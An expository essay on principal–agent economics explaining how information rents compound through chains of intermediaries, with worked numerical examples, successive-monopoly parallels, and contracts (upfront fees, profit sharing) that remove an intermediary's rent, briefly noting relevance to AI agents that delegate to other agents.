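# Information rents in long hierarchies and the limit on how deep delegation can go

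## Why private information earns a rent

An information rent is the profit that a party makes by knowing something that its payer does not. Suppose a builder knows that a job will cost 60,000, while the client knows only that such jobs cost between 50,000 and 100,000. The builder can ask for well over 60,000, and the client, who cannot tell this builder from one with higher costs, may do best to pay. Economists study such dealings in principal–agent theory, where the principal wants the work done and pays for it, and the agent, or supplier, does the work.

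In a large firm or a long supply chain, the principal seldom deals directly with the supplier. Work passes down through managers or contractors, each of whom may know something that the people above do not. McAfee and McMillan (1995), in *Organizational Diseconomies of Scale*, argued that private information makes a hierarchy costlier the further the decision maker is from the source of the information, and that a firm with a long hierarchy may not survive in a competitive industry. Whether private information limits long hierarchies in this way is now also a question for AI agents that hand parts of a task to other AI agents. The reasoning starts with one buyer and one supplier.

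### Hidden information and hidden action

Delegation causes trouble only when the two parties want different things and one knows more than the other. Laffont and Martimort (2001) point out in *The Theory of Incentives I* that if a supplier had its own aims but no private information, the principal could write a contract that controlled it perfectly.

A supplier can conceal what it knows or what it does. Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, called these cases hidden information and hidden action. The older names, adverse selection and moral hazard, come from the insurance trade. A physician's diligence is a hidden action because the patient cannot check it. A planning office faces hidden information when it does not know how much its factories could produce. The factories have reason to keep quiet, since an office that underestimates their capacity will set easier targets.

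Hidden action produces a rent of its own when the supplier is poor. Suppose careful work costs the supplier 0.1 and raises the chance of a good result from 0.5 to 0.75, and the principal sees only the result. A bonus of 0.4 for a good result is just enough to make care worthwhile, because care then adds 0.1 to the expected bonus. But a careful supplier earns the bonus with probability 0.75, so it expects to receive 0.3 and keeps a rent of 0.2 after the cost of care. A supplier with savings could pay the principal 0.2 in advance for the chance to earn the bonus, which would eliminate the rent. A supplier without savings cannot pay in advance, and the principal cannot fine it for a bad result.

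Economists call this condition limited liability, which means that nobody can make a party pay more than it has. Martimort, Poudou and Thomas (2025), in *Optimal Contracts under Moral Hazard, Adverse Selection and Limited Liability*, call the 0.2 a liability rent to distinguish it from the information rent that a supplier earns by knowing its own cost. They also find that the two rents interact, because a low-cost supplier that already earns a large information rent can post that money as a bond, which lets the principal get full effort from the supplier.

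### One buyer, one supplier, one price

In the standard example of hidden information, a principal values a piece of work at v = 1. A supplier knows its own cost c of doing the work, but the principal knows only that c is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The principal offers a price b, which the supplier accepts or rejects.

A supplier accepts whenever its cost is below the price b, so the chance of a deal is b. Each deal leaves the principal 1 − b, so the principal expects (1 − b)b, which is largest at b = 1/2. At that price, the supplier accepts half the time and the principal expects 0.25. Suppliers that accept have an average cost of 0.25, so they gain 0.25 on average, or 0.125 when refusals are included.

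| Price offered | Chance of a deal | Principal expects | Supplier expects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.188 | 0.031 | 0.219 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.188 | 0.281 | 0.469 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Cost known, price equal to c | 1.00 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |

If the principal knew the supplier's cost c, it would pay exactly c, every deal would go through, and it would keep the whole 0.5. Because it doesn't know c, it keeps only 0.25. Of the 0.25 it loses, half goes to the supplier as an information rent. The other 0.125 is the value of worthwhile deals that don't happen, those with suppliers whose costs lie between 0.5 and 1.

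The principal accepts losing high-cost suppliers because it cannot raise the price for them alone. A supplier with a cost of 0.2 would also collect the raise meant for one with a cost of 0.55. Suppose the principal raises the price from 0.5 to 0.6. It adds a supplier in an extra tenth of all cases, at a margin of 0.4 each, for a gain of 0.04. But it also pays 0.1 more in the half of all cases where the supplier would have accepted 0.5, which costs it 0.05.

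Myerson's *Optimal Auction Design* (1981) covers the reverse case, in which the buyer holds the private information. A seller owns an object she has no use for, and the only possible buyer values it at between 0 and 100, with all values equally likely. The seller does best by refusing any offer below 50, which gives an expected revenue of 25. If she accepted every offer, she would get nothing, because the buyer would never admit to more than a tiny value.

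### The virtual cost

The same trade-off has a compact form that works for any spread of costs. Write F(c) for the probability that the supplier's cost is c or less, and f(c) for the density at c, which measures how thickly the possible costs cluster around that point. Now let the principal raise its price from c by a sliver. It gains new deals in proportion to f(c), and each of them costs it c. It also pays the sliver extra to every cheaper supplier, and the probability of meeting one of those is F(c). Spread the extra payment over the new deals and each of them really costs the principal

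c + F(c)/f(c).

This is the virtual cost, which is the true cost plus the rent the principal must leave to other suppliers in order to buy from a supplier with that cost. The principal should buy if the virtual cost is at most v. In the example, F(c) = c and f(c) = 1, so the virtual cost is 2c, and 2c ≤ 1 again gives the cut-off of 1/2. *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs* (Baron and Myerson, 1982) made the expression standard. In its model, a regulator sets a firm's prices and subsidies according to the cost the firm reports.

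The loss depends on how wide the range of possible costs is. If costs are instead spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6, with the same average of 0.5, the virtual cost is 2c − 0.4. This reaches only 0.8 for the highest-cost supplier, so the principal buys from everyone at a price of 0.6 and keeps 0.4. The supplier still earns an average rent of 0.1, but this is a pure transfer because every worthwhile trade takes place.

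When the principal can vary the size of the order, it shrinks the order meant for an inefficient supplier instead of refusing the deal. Laffont and Martimort consider two possible suppliers, one efficient and one inefficient. Suppose their unit costs are 2 and 3, and the principal offers 30 for an order of 10 units designed for the inefficient supplier. The efficient supplier could pretend to be inefficient, fill that order and make a profit of 10, so any order meant for the efficient supplier must give it at least that much profit. Cutting the inefficient supplier's order to 9 units reduces this rent to 9.

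Arrow explains why some cut of this kind is profitable, using a public utility that sells to heavy and light users. At the efficient quantity, the last unit is worth what it costs, so a small cut loses almost nothing, while the rent saved is proportional to the cut. Arrow shows that the utility gains from a small enough cut whatever the mix of customers, though the best size of the cut depends on the mix.

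### When the supplier could pay in advance

So far, the supplier has known its cost before signing. The rent can disappear if the two parties sign before either knows c. For example, the principal could charge 0.5 for the contract and then pay 1 for the work. The supplier will do the work whatever its cost, since c is never above 1. It expects to earn 0.5 on the work, which the fee exactly offsets. The principal ends up with 0.5, which is what it would expect to earn if it knew the cost.

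The difficulty is the supplier whose cost turns out to be 0.9. It earns 0.1 on the work after paying 0.5 for the contract, and is 0.4 out of pocket. Under limited liability it cannot sign such a contract, and once the principal has to make sure that no supplier ends below zero, the best it can do is the price of 1/2 and the profit of 0.25. So an information rent needs more than a secret. The supplier must either hold the secret when it signs or be unable to bear a loss afterwards. (A supplier that could bear the loss but dreads risk would also want compensation for it.)

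### Why nothing beats dealing directly

Instead of naming a single price, the principal could haggle, offer a menu of contracts or run several rounds of bids. The revelation principle makes it possible to compare all the schemes the principal might invent. In Myerson's version, any scheme has an equivalent in which every party tells the principal what it knows, no party expects to gain by lying, and everyone expects the same payoff as under the original scheme.

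In the proof, the principal asks each party for its private information, works out what that party would have done under the original scheme, and carries out the result. Lying to the principal therefore has the same effect as acting, under the original scheme, as if one's information were different. Each party was already doing what was best for it under that scheme, so none can gain by lying.

Under any scheme in the one-supplier example, a supplier of cost c can imitate one whose cost is 0.01 higher, receive the same payment, and save 0.01 whenever the deal goes through. To keep it honest, the scheme must leave it a rent larger than the other supplier's by at least that saving. Mookherjee (2009), in *Incentives in Hierarchies*, gives the general formula: a supplier's rent is the sum of these small steps from its own cost up to the highest possible one. At a price of 1/2, a supplier with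 a cost of 0.2 collects 0.3. After rents, the principal's average profit is the average of each deal's value minus its virtual cost, which is 1 − 2c here. The principal can therefore earn at most the sum of 1 − 2c over the costs where it is positive. This is 0.25, which the plain offer of 1/2 already earns, so haggling cannot improve on it.

The principle applies to hierarchies because a chain of contracts is also a scheme. A principal that contracts with an intermediary (a party that passes the work and the payment down) could achieve the same outcome by hearing from everyone directly and ordering it. In the example, then, no chain can bring the principal more than 0.25, and it may well bring less. Mookherjee (2006), in *Decentralization, Hierarchies, and Incentives*, notes that the comparison must include the same people on both sides. If the intermediary knows something about the supplier's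 cost, the chain should be compared with a principal that consults the intermediary but makes the decision itself.

Mookherjee's 2006 survey also lists the theorem's assumptions: communicating, processing information and writing complicated contracts cost nothing, the agents do not collude, and the principal can commit to a scheme and not renegotiate it later. Commitment matters even with a single supplier. If the supplier refuses an offer of 1/2, the principal knows that c is above 1/2 and would now like to offer 3/4. A supplier with a cost of 0.4 that anticipates this will refuse the first offer, so the original plan fails. Real principals delegate routinely, largely because these assumptions fail, but the theorem provides a benchmark for measuring what a chain costs.

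### The puzzle of the firm that stops growing

McAfee and McMillan wanted to explain why a firm cannot grow indefinitely by adding managers, which has been hard to derive. Mookherjee's 2009 chapter traces the attempts back to Oliver Williamson's 1967 model. One manager can oversee only so many people, so a growing firm must add layers. Williamson assumed that each layer loses a fixed share of output, which limits the firm's size, but he did not derive this loss from anyone's incentives. His assumption was motivated partly by psychology experiments in which a message degrades as it passes from person to person, though each person believes it has been passed on intact.

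Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz tried in 1978 to derive the loss from the behaviour of self-interested employees. In their model, workers slack off unless a supervisor might catch them, and supervisors slack off unless somebody watches them in turn. Adding layers does not make this problem worse. If hiring one layer of workers pays better than working alone, the owner can use the same wage and inspection rate at every layer above, everyone keeps working, and profit grows without bound as the firm adds layers. Shirking alone, at least in this form, therefore does not limit the size of a firm.

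In *Organizational Diseconomies of Scale*, the working paper behind their 1995 article, McAfee and McMillan (1990) turn from hidden action to hidden information. They start from the trade-off in the one-supplier example, where people inside the firm extract rents from what they know and the owner recovers some of the rent by distorting production. The waste varies with the length of the managerial hierarchy, and the cost of running the hierarchy limits the size of the firm. An intermediary can earn a rent even without any special initial knowledge of the supplier's cost, as long as the owner never talks to the supplier and the intermediary has too little money to pay in advance for the rents its position will bring.

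## How rents compound from tier to tier

McAfee and McMillan's model puts an intermediary, who does none of the work, between the principal and the supplier. The intermediary starts out knowing no more about the supplier's cost than the principal does, and earns its rent from what it learns later. As Mookherjee explains, only the intermediary deals with the supplier, so the principal never finds out what the intermediary had to pay.

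Mookherjee regards limited liability as the central point of the 1995 article. An intermediary that cannot bear a loss, like the supplier without savings, cannot pay in advance for its future profits. It is in much the same position as an intermediary that already had private information from the supplier when it signed the contract.

### One intermediary

Adding an intermediary to the one-supplier example, with v = 1 and costs spread evenly from 0 to 1, shows the effect. When the principal deals directly with the supplier, it offers 0.5 and expects a payoff of 0.25. With an intermediary, the principal promises to pay the intermediary a price only on delivery. The intermediary then makes the supplier an offer that the principal does not see.

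Suppose the principal promises 0.5. If the intermediary passes on all of it, the supplier accepts half the time, as before, but the intermediary earns nothing. If it passes on 0.4, it keeps 0.1 in 40% of cases, or 0.04 on average. If it passes on 0.25, it keeps 0.25 in 25% of cases, or 0.0625 on average, which is the most it can earn. So the intermediary offers the supplier 0.25, and the chance of a deal drops from 50% to 25%.

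The principal can raise its price, but the intermediary keeps half of every increase. To get the supplier an offer of 0.5, the principal would have to promise 1, the full value of the work to it. If the principal promises w, the intermediary offers w/2 and the supplier accepts with probability w/2. The principal's expected profit is (1 − w)w/2, which is largest at w = 0.5. That profit is 0.125, half of what the principal would earn without the intermediary.

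McAfee and McMillan stress that production is inefficient even though everyone behaves rationally. Nobody in this example lies, shirks or makes a mistake. The intermediary treats the supplier exactly as the principal would, accepting a lower chance of a deal in return for a better margin. But the principal has already made that trade-off, and the intermediary makes it again on what is left.

### A chain of any length

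With more intermediaries, it is easiest to work from the bottom up. For any offer b that might reach the supplier, we find how much each party further up must receive before it is willing to let that offer through. Let φₖ(b) be the price that must enter the chain above k intermediaries for b to reach the supplier. With no intermediaries, φ₀(b) = b.

Now add an intermediary on top of a chain of k others. It receives w on delivery and pays φₖ(b) to the tier below. If it raises b by a sliver, it gains new deals in proportion to the density f(b), each with a margin of w − φₖ(b). It also pays more on all the deals it would have had anyway. Those happen with probability F(b), and the price it pays on each goes up by φₖ′(b) times the sliver, where φₖ′ is the rate at which the required price rises with b. The intermediary stops raising b when the gain and the cost are equal, which happens when w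 is

φₖ₊₁(b) = φₖ(b) + φₖ′(b)F(b)/f(b).

The first step of this recursion gives b + F(b)/f(b), the virtual cost of a supplier whose true cost is b. So a single intermediary will pass on an offer of b only if it receives this virtual cost. A second intermediary treats the virtual cost as its own true cost and adds a rent to it. Mookherjee calls this the double marginalization of rents and describes the rents as cascading from one layer to the next.

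When costs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, F(b)/f(b) equals b, so the required price doubles at each step and φₖ(b) = 2ᵏb. To the principal, a supplier with cost c behind m intermediaries therefore looks like a direct supplier with cost 2ᵐc. The principal applies the same reasoning as everyone below it and chooses b so that φₘ₊₁(b) equals its value of 1, which means the supplier receives an offer of 1/2ᵐ⁺¹.

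| Intermediaries (m) | Offer to the supplier, and chance of a deal | Principal expects | Intermediaries expect, together | Supplier expects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0.031 | 0.219 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0.047 | 0.008 | 0.117 |
| 3 | 0.0625 | 0.031 | 0.027 | 0.002 | 0.061 |

Each added intermediary halves the principal's expected profit. If the principal knew c and dealt directly, total surplus would be 0.5. Private information alone reduces this by a quarter, and with three intermediaries the loss is almost nine-tenths.

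In this example, the parties' incentives produce the fixed loss per layer that Williamson assumed. The share lost is one half because costs are spread evenly, and a different spread would give a different share.

*Contracting with a Mechanism Designer* (2025) measures the principal's loss from using an intermediary with a ratio called the price of double marginalization. The ratio is what she could earn by dealing directly with privately informed agents, divided by what she earns through an intermediary. In the example, it is 2 for one intermediary and 8 for three.

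### Rents grow per deal and shrink overall

The rent in each completed deal rises as the chain grows, but the number of completed deals falls faster than the rent rises. The intermediaries' combined income therefore falls, from 0.0625 to 0.027 in the table.

With evenly spread costs, the principal promises 0.5 however long the chain is. Depth changes only how that 0.5 is divided.

| Intermediaries (m) | Average cost of the work done | Rent in a completed deal | Chance of a deal | Expected rent |
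|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.094 |
| 2 | 0.0625 | 0.4375 | 0.125 | 0.055 |
| 3 | 0.031 | 0.469 | 0.0625 | 0.029 |

The share of the principal's payment that covers the cost of the work falls from half with no intermediaries to about a sixteenth with three. The price per job is the same, so the principal would see nothing unusual in its bills, but it would notice that the work seldom gets done.

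Rents are a cost to the principal, but Mookherjee notes that only the misallocation of production matters for social efficiency, because a rent just moves money from one party to another. The fall in the total from 0.375 to 0.061 therefore comes entirely from worthwhile jobs that don't happen. For example, a supplier with a cost of 0.1 could produce a gain of 0.9, but it turns the work down when there are three intermediaries in the chain.

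Intermediaries nearer the principal also keep more of each payment. With three intermediaries, the one nearest the principal keeps 0.25, the next 0.125 and the last 0.0625. Removing any one of them would double the expected profit of the principal and of every intermediary above the one removed. For instance, if the lower of two intermediaries is removed, the principal gains 0.0625, the upper intermediary 0.031 and the supplier 0.023. The removed intermediary had been earning 0.016, so the others could compensate it fully and still be better off, if they had a way to agree on it.

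### When the intermediary does some of the work

In McAfee and McMillan's model, the intermediary only passes work on. Many real intermediaries, such as a main contractor on a building site, also do part of the job. Mookherjee describes how such a contractor earns a rent on two pieces of private information, its own cost and the price it paid its subcontractors, and also tends to keep too much of the work for itself.

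For example, a contractor could do a job itself at a cost of 0.4 or pass it to a subcontractor whose cost is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Using the subcontractor saves the contractor 0.4 minus the price it pays, and it maximizes its expected saving by offering 0.2. A subcontractor with a cost of 0.3 refuses, and the contractor does the job at 0.4. A principal that dealt with both firms directly, knowing only that their costs came from the same range, would have given the job to the cheaper firm. The principal would therefore have used the subcontractor 40% of the time, but the contractor does so only 20% of the time.

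This distortion arises only if one party's work can replace the other's. When the job needs fixed amounts of both, as a wall needs bricks and a bricklayer, the contractor cannot shift work to itself. Rents still stack, because the principal cannot see what the contractor paid.

### When the work is worth much more than it costs

So far the principal has mostly responded to rents by going without the work, but a principal that badly needs the work will pay them. Suppose it wants guaranteed delivery from a supplier whose cost could be anything up to 1. If it deals with the supplier directly, it must offer 1. An intermediary will offer the supplier 1 only if it receives at least 2 itself, because at any lower price it does better to offer less and risk a refusal. The next intermediary up needs 4, so with m intermediaries the principal must pay 2ᵐ for a guarantee. With three, it pays 8 for work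 that costs the supplier 0.5 on average and never more than 1.

The principal pays for the guarantee only if v is at least 2ᵐ⁺¹, because it could instead offer a lower price and risk refusal. The next table repeats the example with v = 10.

| Intermediaries (m) | Principal promises | Supplier's offer | Chance of delivery | Principal expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
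| 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.3125 | 0.3125 | 1.6 |

The first two intermediaries cost the principal money, but all the work still gets done, so the total gain stays at 9.5 and only its division changes. With a third intermediary, guaranteeing delivery becomes too expensive, and the principal settles for delivery in five cases out of eight. From then on, each intermediary halves the principal's profit, just as when v was 1. A more valuable task can therefore support a longer chain before any work is lost, but each doubling of v adds only one tier.

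The principal may also respond by ordering less. If costs are evenly spread starting at zero, it orders until the last unit is worth 2ᵐ⁺¹ times the supplier's true unit cost. How much the order shrinks depends on how sharply demand responds to cost. Each added tier cuts the order by 75% if a 1% rise in cost reduces it by 2%, but by only about 30% if the same rise reduces it by 0.5%. This is one way to see why McAfee and McMillan find that the firm's inefficiency varies with the elasticity of demand as well as the length of the hierarchy.

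### How the spread of costs changes the result

The halving at each tier comes from the assumption that all costs between 0 and 1 are equally likely. Suppose instead that the probability that the cost is at most c is cᵃ, for some positive number a. Most suppliers have low costs when a is low and high costs when a is high, and a = 1 gives the even spread. The term F(b)/f(b) is then b/a, so each tier multiplies the required price by (a + 1)/a and the principal's expected profit by (a/(a + 1))ᵃ.

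| a | Average cost | Principal's profit dealing directly | Share of profit left after each added tier | Principal's profit with three intermediaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.715 | 0.79 | 0.348 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.385 | 0.58 | 0.074 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.50 | 0.031 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.148 | 0.44 | 0.013 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.082 | 0.41 | 0.006 |

The surviving share lies between 1/e (about 0.37) and 1. It approaches 1 when nearly every supplier has a cost close to zero, since the intermediary can then pass on a tiny offer and still expect the supplier to accept. It approaches 1/e when nearly every supplier has a cost close to v. So within this family, an extra tier never takes more than about 63% of the principal's profit, but it takes the largest share when that profit is already small.

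Intermediaries reduce the principal's profit even when the range of costs is narrow. Suppose costs are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6 and the work is worth 1. A principal that deals directly with suppliers offers 0.6, which every supplier accepts, and keeps 0.4. With one intermediary, the principal does best to promise the intermediary 0.7. The intermediary then offers suppliers 0.55, a quarter of them refuse, and the principal's expected profit falls to 0.225. A second intermediary reduces it to 0.1125, and each further one halves it again.

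The longer the chain, the closer the final offer comes to the lowest possible cost. If costs near that point are neither vanishingly rare nor piled up, they are spread almost evenly over a small enough range, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. In a long chain, each tier therefore again comes close to halving the chance of a deal.

Rents can also stop compounding. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of supplier, with costs of 0.2 and 0.6, and the work is worth 1.5. If the principal deals with suppliers directly, it pays 0.6, always gets the work and keeps 0.9. An intermediary will offer suppliers 0.6 only if it receives at least 1 for the work, because otherwise it does better by offering 0.2 and using only cheap suppliers. Paying 1 would leave the principal with 0.5, so it promises the intermediary 0.2 instead and forgoes the expensive suppliers. The intermediary passes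 on the full 0.2, since no supplier would accept less, and the principal's expected profit is 0.65. Adding more intermediaries would not change that profit.

How much rents compound depends on how many suppliers have exactly the lowest cost. When costs are spread smoothly, almost none do, so a lower offer always has some chance of being accepted, and every tier tries one. When a large share of suppliers have the same known lowest cost, an offer at that cost is safe and no supplier will accept less, which limits the rents the chain can take. Rents therefore compound most where costs vary widely and continuously.

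### Successive monopolies

A much older problem in economics has the same arithmetic. Suppose a monopoly manufacturer sells to a monopoly retailer, who sells to the public. If the product costs nothing to make and the number of buyers at a price p is 1 − p, a single firm running both stages would charge 0.5 and sell 0.5. If the firms are separate, the manufacturer charges the retailer 0.5 and the retailer charges the public 0.75, so only 0.25 is sold. The manufacturer makes 0.125 and the retailer 0.0625, the same profits as the principal and the intermediary in the chain with m = 1.

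Economists usually credit this result to a 1950 article by Joseph Spengler. Linnemer (2022), in *Doubling Back on Double Marginalization*, finds that the article contains only a numerical example and no formal proof. Spengler's contribution was to argue that antitrust law should not treat mergers between a firm and its customer as illegal in themselves. Antoine Augustin Cournot had published the underlying analysis in 1838, for separate monopolists selling the copper and zinc that go into brass. A year later Charles Ellet, an American engineer, showed that splitting a transport line between two companies raises the total toll by a third. Cournot and Ellet both saw that a merger would benefit the firms and their customers.

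Linnemer also works out the price for any number of successive monopolies. With the straight-line demand used above, each added stage halves the quantity sold. Linnemer's formula covers a whole family of demand curves, whose mirror image is the set of cost spreads cᵃ. They match because a demand curve is also a distribution of private information. It shows how many buyers value the product above each price, just as F shows how many suppliers have a cost below each offer. Markups raise the price in the shop, where the hidden fact is the customer's valuation, and lower the offer in the hierarchy, where it is the supplier's cost.

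*Multistage Intermediation in Display Advertising* studies a modern chain of this kind, in which advertisers with private valuations buy space on web pages through several tiers of intermediaries. These intermediaries buy space only if a customer further down the chain wants it, so they are never left with unsold stock, just as the intermediaries in the example owe nothing if the supplier refuses.

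Merging is a less reliable remedy in hierarchies than in markets. When a manufacturer and a retailer merge, one markup disappears because a single owner then sets a single price. Turning an outside contractor into a department changes nothing if the department's manager still deals alone with the supplier and keeps part of what passes through. Mookherjee points out that agents in these models look the same whether they are inside or outside a firm. McAfee and McMillan accordingly present the loss as a cost of running the firm.

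The combined markup of successive monopolies also depends on whether they set prices simultaneously or in sequence. Ellet derived his figure of one third by assuming that both companies set their tolls at the same time, each taking the other's as given. Francis Edgeworth objected in 1897 that one firm would move first and anticipate the other's response, which would raise the total toll by half. Linnemer finds that moving in sequence increases the overall distortion unless demand is very convex, meaning that it flattens out sharply at high prices.

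If the principal and all m intermediaries fixed their margins simultaneously, the supplier would receive an offer of 1/(m + 2) instead of 1/2ᵐ⁺¹. With three intermediaries, that is 0.2 rather than 0.0625. The offer would still shrink with every tier, but it would no longer halve each time. The halving occurs because each party commits to a price knowing that everyone below will respond to it. That assumption is natural for a hierarchy in which contracts pass down one tier at a time, but not for one in which every tier charges a standard fee known in advance.

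*Mechanism Design with Strategic Mediators* (2015) gives some independent support for the idea that harm compounds across layers. It studies where to place a facility when people report their locations through intermediaries with their own aims. One layer of intermediaries makes the outcome moderately worse, and additional layers make it much worse. The model has no supplier's cost or markup, so it does not test McAfee and McMillan's mechanism, but it suggests that the harm from self-interested layers can grow quickly for other reasons too.

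### What the result depends on

Rents compound only if the intermediary does not know the supplier's cost, c. If it could see c exactly, it would pay the supplier only c, and it would go ahead whenever c was below the price it had been promised. The principal would be in the same position as if it dealt with the supplier directly, so it would again offer 0.5 and expect 0.25. The intermediary would collect the rent that the supplier used to get. If every intermediary in a long chain knew c, the principal would still expect 0.25 at any depth. Compounding therefore requires new private information at each tier, even though a single piece is enough to create a rent at the bottom of the chain.

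The outcome also depends on who names the price. In the example, each party makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer to the better-informed party below, and value is lost because the less-informed party bargains hard. If offers went up the chain instead, the supplier would ask for 1, knowing that the work is worth that much to the principal, and each intermediary would pass the request along. Every worthwhile job would get done, and the supplier would keep the whole gain. The principal would earn nothing, so it would be unlikely to choose this arrangement.

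Without limited liability, the intermediary could pay in advance for its place in the chain, which can eliminate the loss. But wealth may not be enough if the intermediary dislikes risk. Mookherjee reports that Antoine Faure-Grimaud and David Martimort (2001) replaced limited liability with risk aversion and found a similar cost of delegation, because the principal must compensate the intermediary for bearing the uncertainty about the supplier's cost.

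The example also has only one party at each tier. If the supplier or any intermediary had a rival willing to accept a thinner margin, the numbers would change considerably.

Finally, the intermediaries in the example do not find the supplier, organize the work, save the principal time or contribute anything else, so the principal would do best to remove them all. The example therefore measures only the cost of a tier. McAfee and McMillan conclude that a firm with a long hierarchy may not survive in a competitive industry, but that conclusion depends on weighing this cost against what the extra tiers make possible.

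## Contracts that remove the intermediary's rent

An intermediary without money loses nothing if the supplier refuses a low offer. If the intermediary has money, the principal can charge it for its position, and the loss from adding a tier can shrink or disappear.

### Selling the intermediary its position

In the example with one intermediary, v = 1 and costs spread evenly from 0 to 1, suppose the principal charges the intermediary 0.25 at signing and promises it 1, the full value of the work, on delivery. An offer of b then earns the intermediary 1 − b whenever the supplier accepts, the same as the principal would earn by making that offer directly. The intermediary therefore offers 0.5 and expects to earn 0.25, which exactly covers the fee. The principal makes nothing on the work but keeps the 0.25 fee, which is as much as it could expect to earn without an intermediary.

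The intermediary breaks even only on average. If the supplier accepts, the intermediary receives 1 and pays out 0.5, which leaves it 0.25 ahead after the upfront fee of 0.25. If the supplier refuses, it loses the fee. The same contract could be written as a deposit of 0.25, which the principal returns on delivery along with another 0.75. Someone else could pay the deposit, such as a parent company for its subsidiary or an owner for an AI agent.

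Now suppose the intermediary can lose at most L. If the principal promises w on delivery, the intermediary offers the supplier w/2 and expects to earn w²/4, so it will pay a fee of up to w²/4 if it has the money. The principal's best contract depends on L.

| Most the intermediary can lose (L) | Principal promises | Offer to the supplier, and chance of a deal | Principal expects | Intermediary expects | Supplier expects | Total |
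|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0.031 | 0.219 |
| 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.155 | 0.0325 | 0.031 | 0.219 |
| 0.0625 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.1875 | 0 | 0.031 | 0.219 |
| 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.210 | 0 | 0.045 | 0.255 |
| 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.240 | 0 | 0.080 | 0.320 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.375 |

Up to L = 1/16, the fee only moves money from the intermediary to the principal. The principal still promises 0.5, the supplier still gets an offer of 0.25, and the principal earns 1/8 + L. At 1/16 the fee takes all of the intermediary's expected profit. Beyond that point, the principal can collect a larger fee only by making the intermediary's position more valuable, so it raises the promised payment w until the intermediary's expected profit, w²/4, equals L. The supplier's offer is then √L and the principal earns √L − L. More work gets done as L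 grows, until at L = 1/4 the principal has recovered its whole loss. The early increases in L help the principal most, and an intermediary who can pay a quarter of the full fee lets the principal recover half of its loss.

The information is the same in every row of the table and only the intermediary's wealth changes. When that wealth is large enough, the loss disappears. *A theory of delegated contracting* describes the rent in a similar way. In its model, limited liability protects the intermediary, and the principal has to pay the intermediary what it could get by departing from the plan.

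Seeing the price would also solve the problem in this example. If the principal could observe what the supplier receives, it could reimburse the intermediary for any price up to 0.5 and add a tiny bonus on delivery. Even a penniless intermediary would then offer 0.5, because a lower offer would only reduce its chance of the bonus. So when an intermediary does none of the work, the loss requires both a hidden price and a lack of money. (Reimbursement fails if the supplier issues an inflated invoice and hands part of the money back.)

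### A contractor with costs of its own

The problem is harder when the intermediary also does some of the work and has a private cost. In *Hierarchical Decentralization of Incentive Contracts*, Melumad, Mookherjee and Reichelstein (1995) showed that a principal can still hire one prime supplier, let it subcontract part of the job to a second, and do as well as if it had contracted with both directly.

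According to Mookherjee, a contract can remove the intermediary's rent only if the principal observes either what the prime supplier pays the subcontractor or how much of the work the prime supplier does itself. The principal must also use top-down contracting, signing with the prime supplier before that supplier has dealt with the subcontractor. The prime supplier must be indifferent to risk and able to bear a loss.

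For example, suppose a contractor and its subcontractor could each do the whole job, which is worth 1 to the principal. Each firm's cost is known only to that firm and is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. A principal that dealt with both would hold an auction, give the job to the cheaper firm if its cost was below 0.5, and expect a profit of 0.417.

To get the same result through the contractor alone, the principal charges the contractor 0.125 at signing and gives it half the profit on the job. The contract defines that profit as 1 minus what the contractor pays the subcontractor, with no deduction for the contractor's own costs.

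A contractor with a cost of 0.4 receives 0.5 for doing the job itself, which leaves 0.1 after its cost. If it subcontracts at a price p, it earns (1 − p)/2, which is 0.4 − p/2 more than it would earn by doing the job. Its best offer is 0.4, which the subcontractor accepts whenever it is the cheaper firm. Without this contract, the contractor offered only 0.2 and kept too much work for itself, because it bore the whole subcontract price. Here the principal bears half of that price. A contractor whose own cost is above 0.5 never does the job, and offers the subcontractor 0.5. In every case the same firm does the work as in the auction, and the principal's expected payoff is again 0.417.

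The share of one half is the contractor's true cost divided by its virtual cost, or c/(2c). With other cost distributions, the right share varies with the contractor's own cost, so the contractor must report that cost, and the principal adjusts the fixed payment so that the contractor reports truthfully. Mookherjee explains that if the principal sees who does the work but not the subcontract price, it can tax the contractor's own work instead. The tax equals the rent part of the virtual cost, which is 0.4 for a contractor with a cost of 0.4. The job then costs that contractor 0.8 in total, and its best offer to the subcontractor is again 0.4.

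### What goes wrong without each condition

Melumad and colleagues find that their conditions on monitoring and the order of contracting are generally necessary as well as sufficient. Suppose the principal in the contractor example sees only whether somebody has done the job. Its best contract with a single price and a single fee pays about 0.57 on delivery and charges 0.08 at signing, for an expected profit of about 0.38. The contractor with a cost of 0.4 goes back to offering the subcontractor 0.2, and often does work that the subcontractor could have done for less.

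Observation matters less when the job needs fixed amounts of both firms' work, but the contractor then wants to take on too many jobs. Suppose the contractor's part costs it 0.2 and the finished job is worth 1. The principal counts both firms' rents as costs, so it wants the job done only if the subcontractor's cost is below 0.3. A contractor that receives the full value of the job would go ahead if the subcontractor's cost were below 0.4, because it doesn't count its own rent as a cost. Mookherjee suggests that this may help explain why managers build empires. One remedy, which David Baron and David Besanko studied in 1992, is for the principal to decide how much to produce and leave only the subcontracting to the contractor.

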